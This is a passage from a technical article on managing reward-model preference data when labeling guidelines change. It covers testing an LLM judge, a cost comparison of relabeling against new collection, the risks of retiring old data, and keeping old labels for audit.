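A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed. Another model wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The same judge passed the satisfying answer and failed the violating one in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and did the reverse in 17.8%. So this judge was unreliable even when the rule didn't change. Larger models may do much better, as they did at grading propositions for Rule-Based Rewards, but a developer shouldn't assume they will.

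Before using a model to relabel old preference data, the developer can test it on pairs that people have judged under both the old and new guidelines. The model should reverse its choice on pairs where people reversed theirs and keep it on the others. Testing only on the reversed pairs could make a model that changes its answers at random appear to follow the new guidelines. If the model passes, it can relabel the remaining pairs, with people checking a sample from each topic.

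### When relabeling beats new collection

A new pair usually costs more than a new label for an old pair, because someone has to write a prompt or hold a conversation first. Prices vary with the task, but suppose a new pair costs \$5 and relabeling an old one costs \$2. A developer with 10,000 old pairs and \$6,000 could then buy 1,200 new pairs or relabel 3,000 old ones.

A rough measure of a dataset's value is the number of correct labels minus the number of outdated ones, since each outdated label cancels a correct one. By this measure, a new pair adds 1 and correcting an outdated label adds 2. Suppose also that a reward model can select 3,000 pairs in which outdated labels are more common than average. Outdated labels make up 25% of the selected pairs if 10% of the whole batch is outdated, and 60% if 30% is.

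| Use of the money | 10% of labels outdated | 30% of labels outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Collect 1,200 new pairs | 9,200 | 5,200 |
| Relabel 3,000 random pairs | 8,600 | 5,800 |
| Relabel the 3,000 selected pairs | 9,500 | 7,600 |
| Flip the selected labels unchecked and collect 1,200 new pairs | 6,200 | 6,400 |

When 10% of labels are outdated, random relabeling is worse than new collection, but targeted relabeling is slightly better. When 30% are outdated, both kinds of relabeling win. In general, if a pair's label has probability $q$ of being outdated, relabeling it is a better use of money than new collection when

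$$q>\frac{\text{price of relabeling}}{2\times\text{price of a new pair}}=\frac{2}{2\times5}=20\%$$

Paying to relabel a selected group also stops being worthwhile when more than 80% of its labels are outdated, because the developer does better to flip them all for free and spend the money on new pairs.

The same threshold applies to relabeling the whole dataset, which would cost \$20,000 and bring the total to 10,000. Spending that money on 4,000 new pairs instead would bring the total to 12,000 if 10% of the old labels are outdated, or 8,000 if 30% are.

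Two adjustments make relabeling less attractive. If 10% of the fresh labels are themselves wrong, the threshold rises from 20% to 26%. New pairs also contain the current policy's answers, which are the most important ones for the reward model to score well. If that makes a new pair worth twice as much as an old one, the threshold doubles from 20% to 40%. However cheap relabeling is, it can't add kinds of answers that are missing from the old pairs.

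### What retirement loses

Retiring old data has no upfront cost and is reasonable when the labels are wrong and the old answers no longer resemble anything the policy produces. But a developer who retires a whole round also loses the correct labels in it. CharacterFlywheel's reward models stayed accurate on old batches as new batches were added, which suggests that keeping old data needn't make a reward model worse.

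When a smaller new round of preference data replaces an old dataset, rare cases are the first to disappear. If a type of medical emergency comes up once in 5,000 prompts, a dataset of 100,000 pairs will contain about 20 examples, but a new round of 5,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing none. The reward model may then score answers about that emergency inaccurately, and a test set drawn from the same round probably wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer can keep the rare prompts when retiring the rest of the old data and have current raters judge them again.

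Retiring data can also remove a group's preferences from the dataset. If the only three raters from one country left after the second round, retiring the rounds they worked on deletes all evidence of their preferences. Relabeling has a similar effect when it replaces their judgments with the current team's. Before retiring or overwriting a batch, the developer should check which groups of raters supplied it.

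Old labels are also the baseline for measuring change. If a developer overwrites them, nobody can later tell whether the raters, the guidelines or the public's values had changed, or check whether the relabeling was a mistake. It is safer to remove old labels from training but store them with any new label for the same pair, along with the rater, date, guideline version and model for each. If privacy rules require the developer to delete individual records, it can first save the win rates for each topic and round so that analysts can still measure how far judgments moved.
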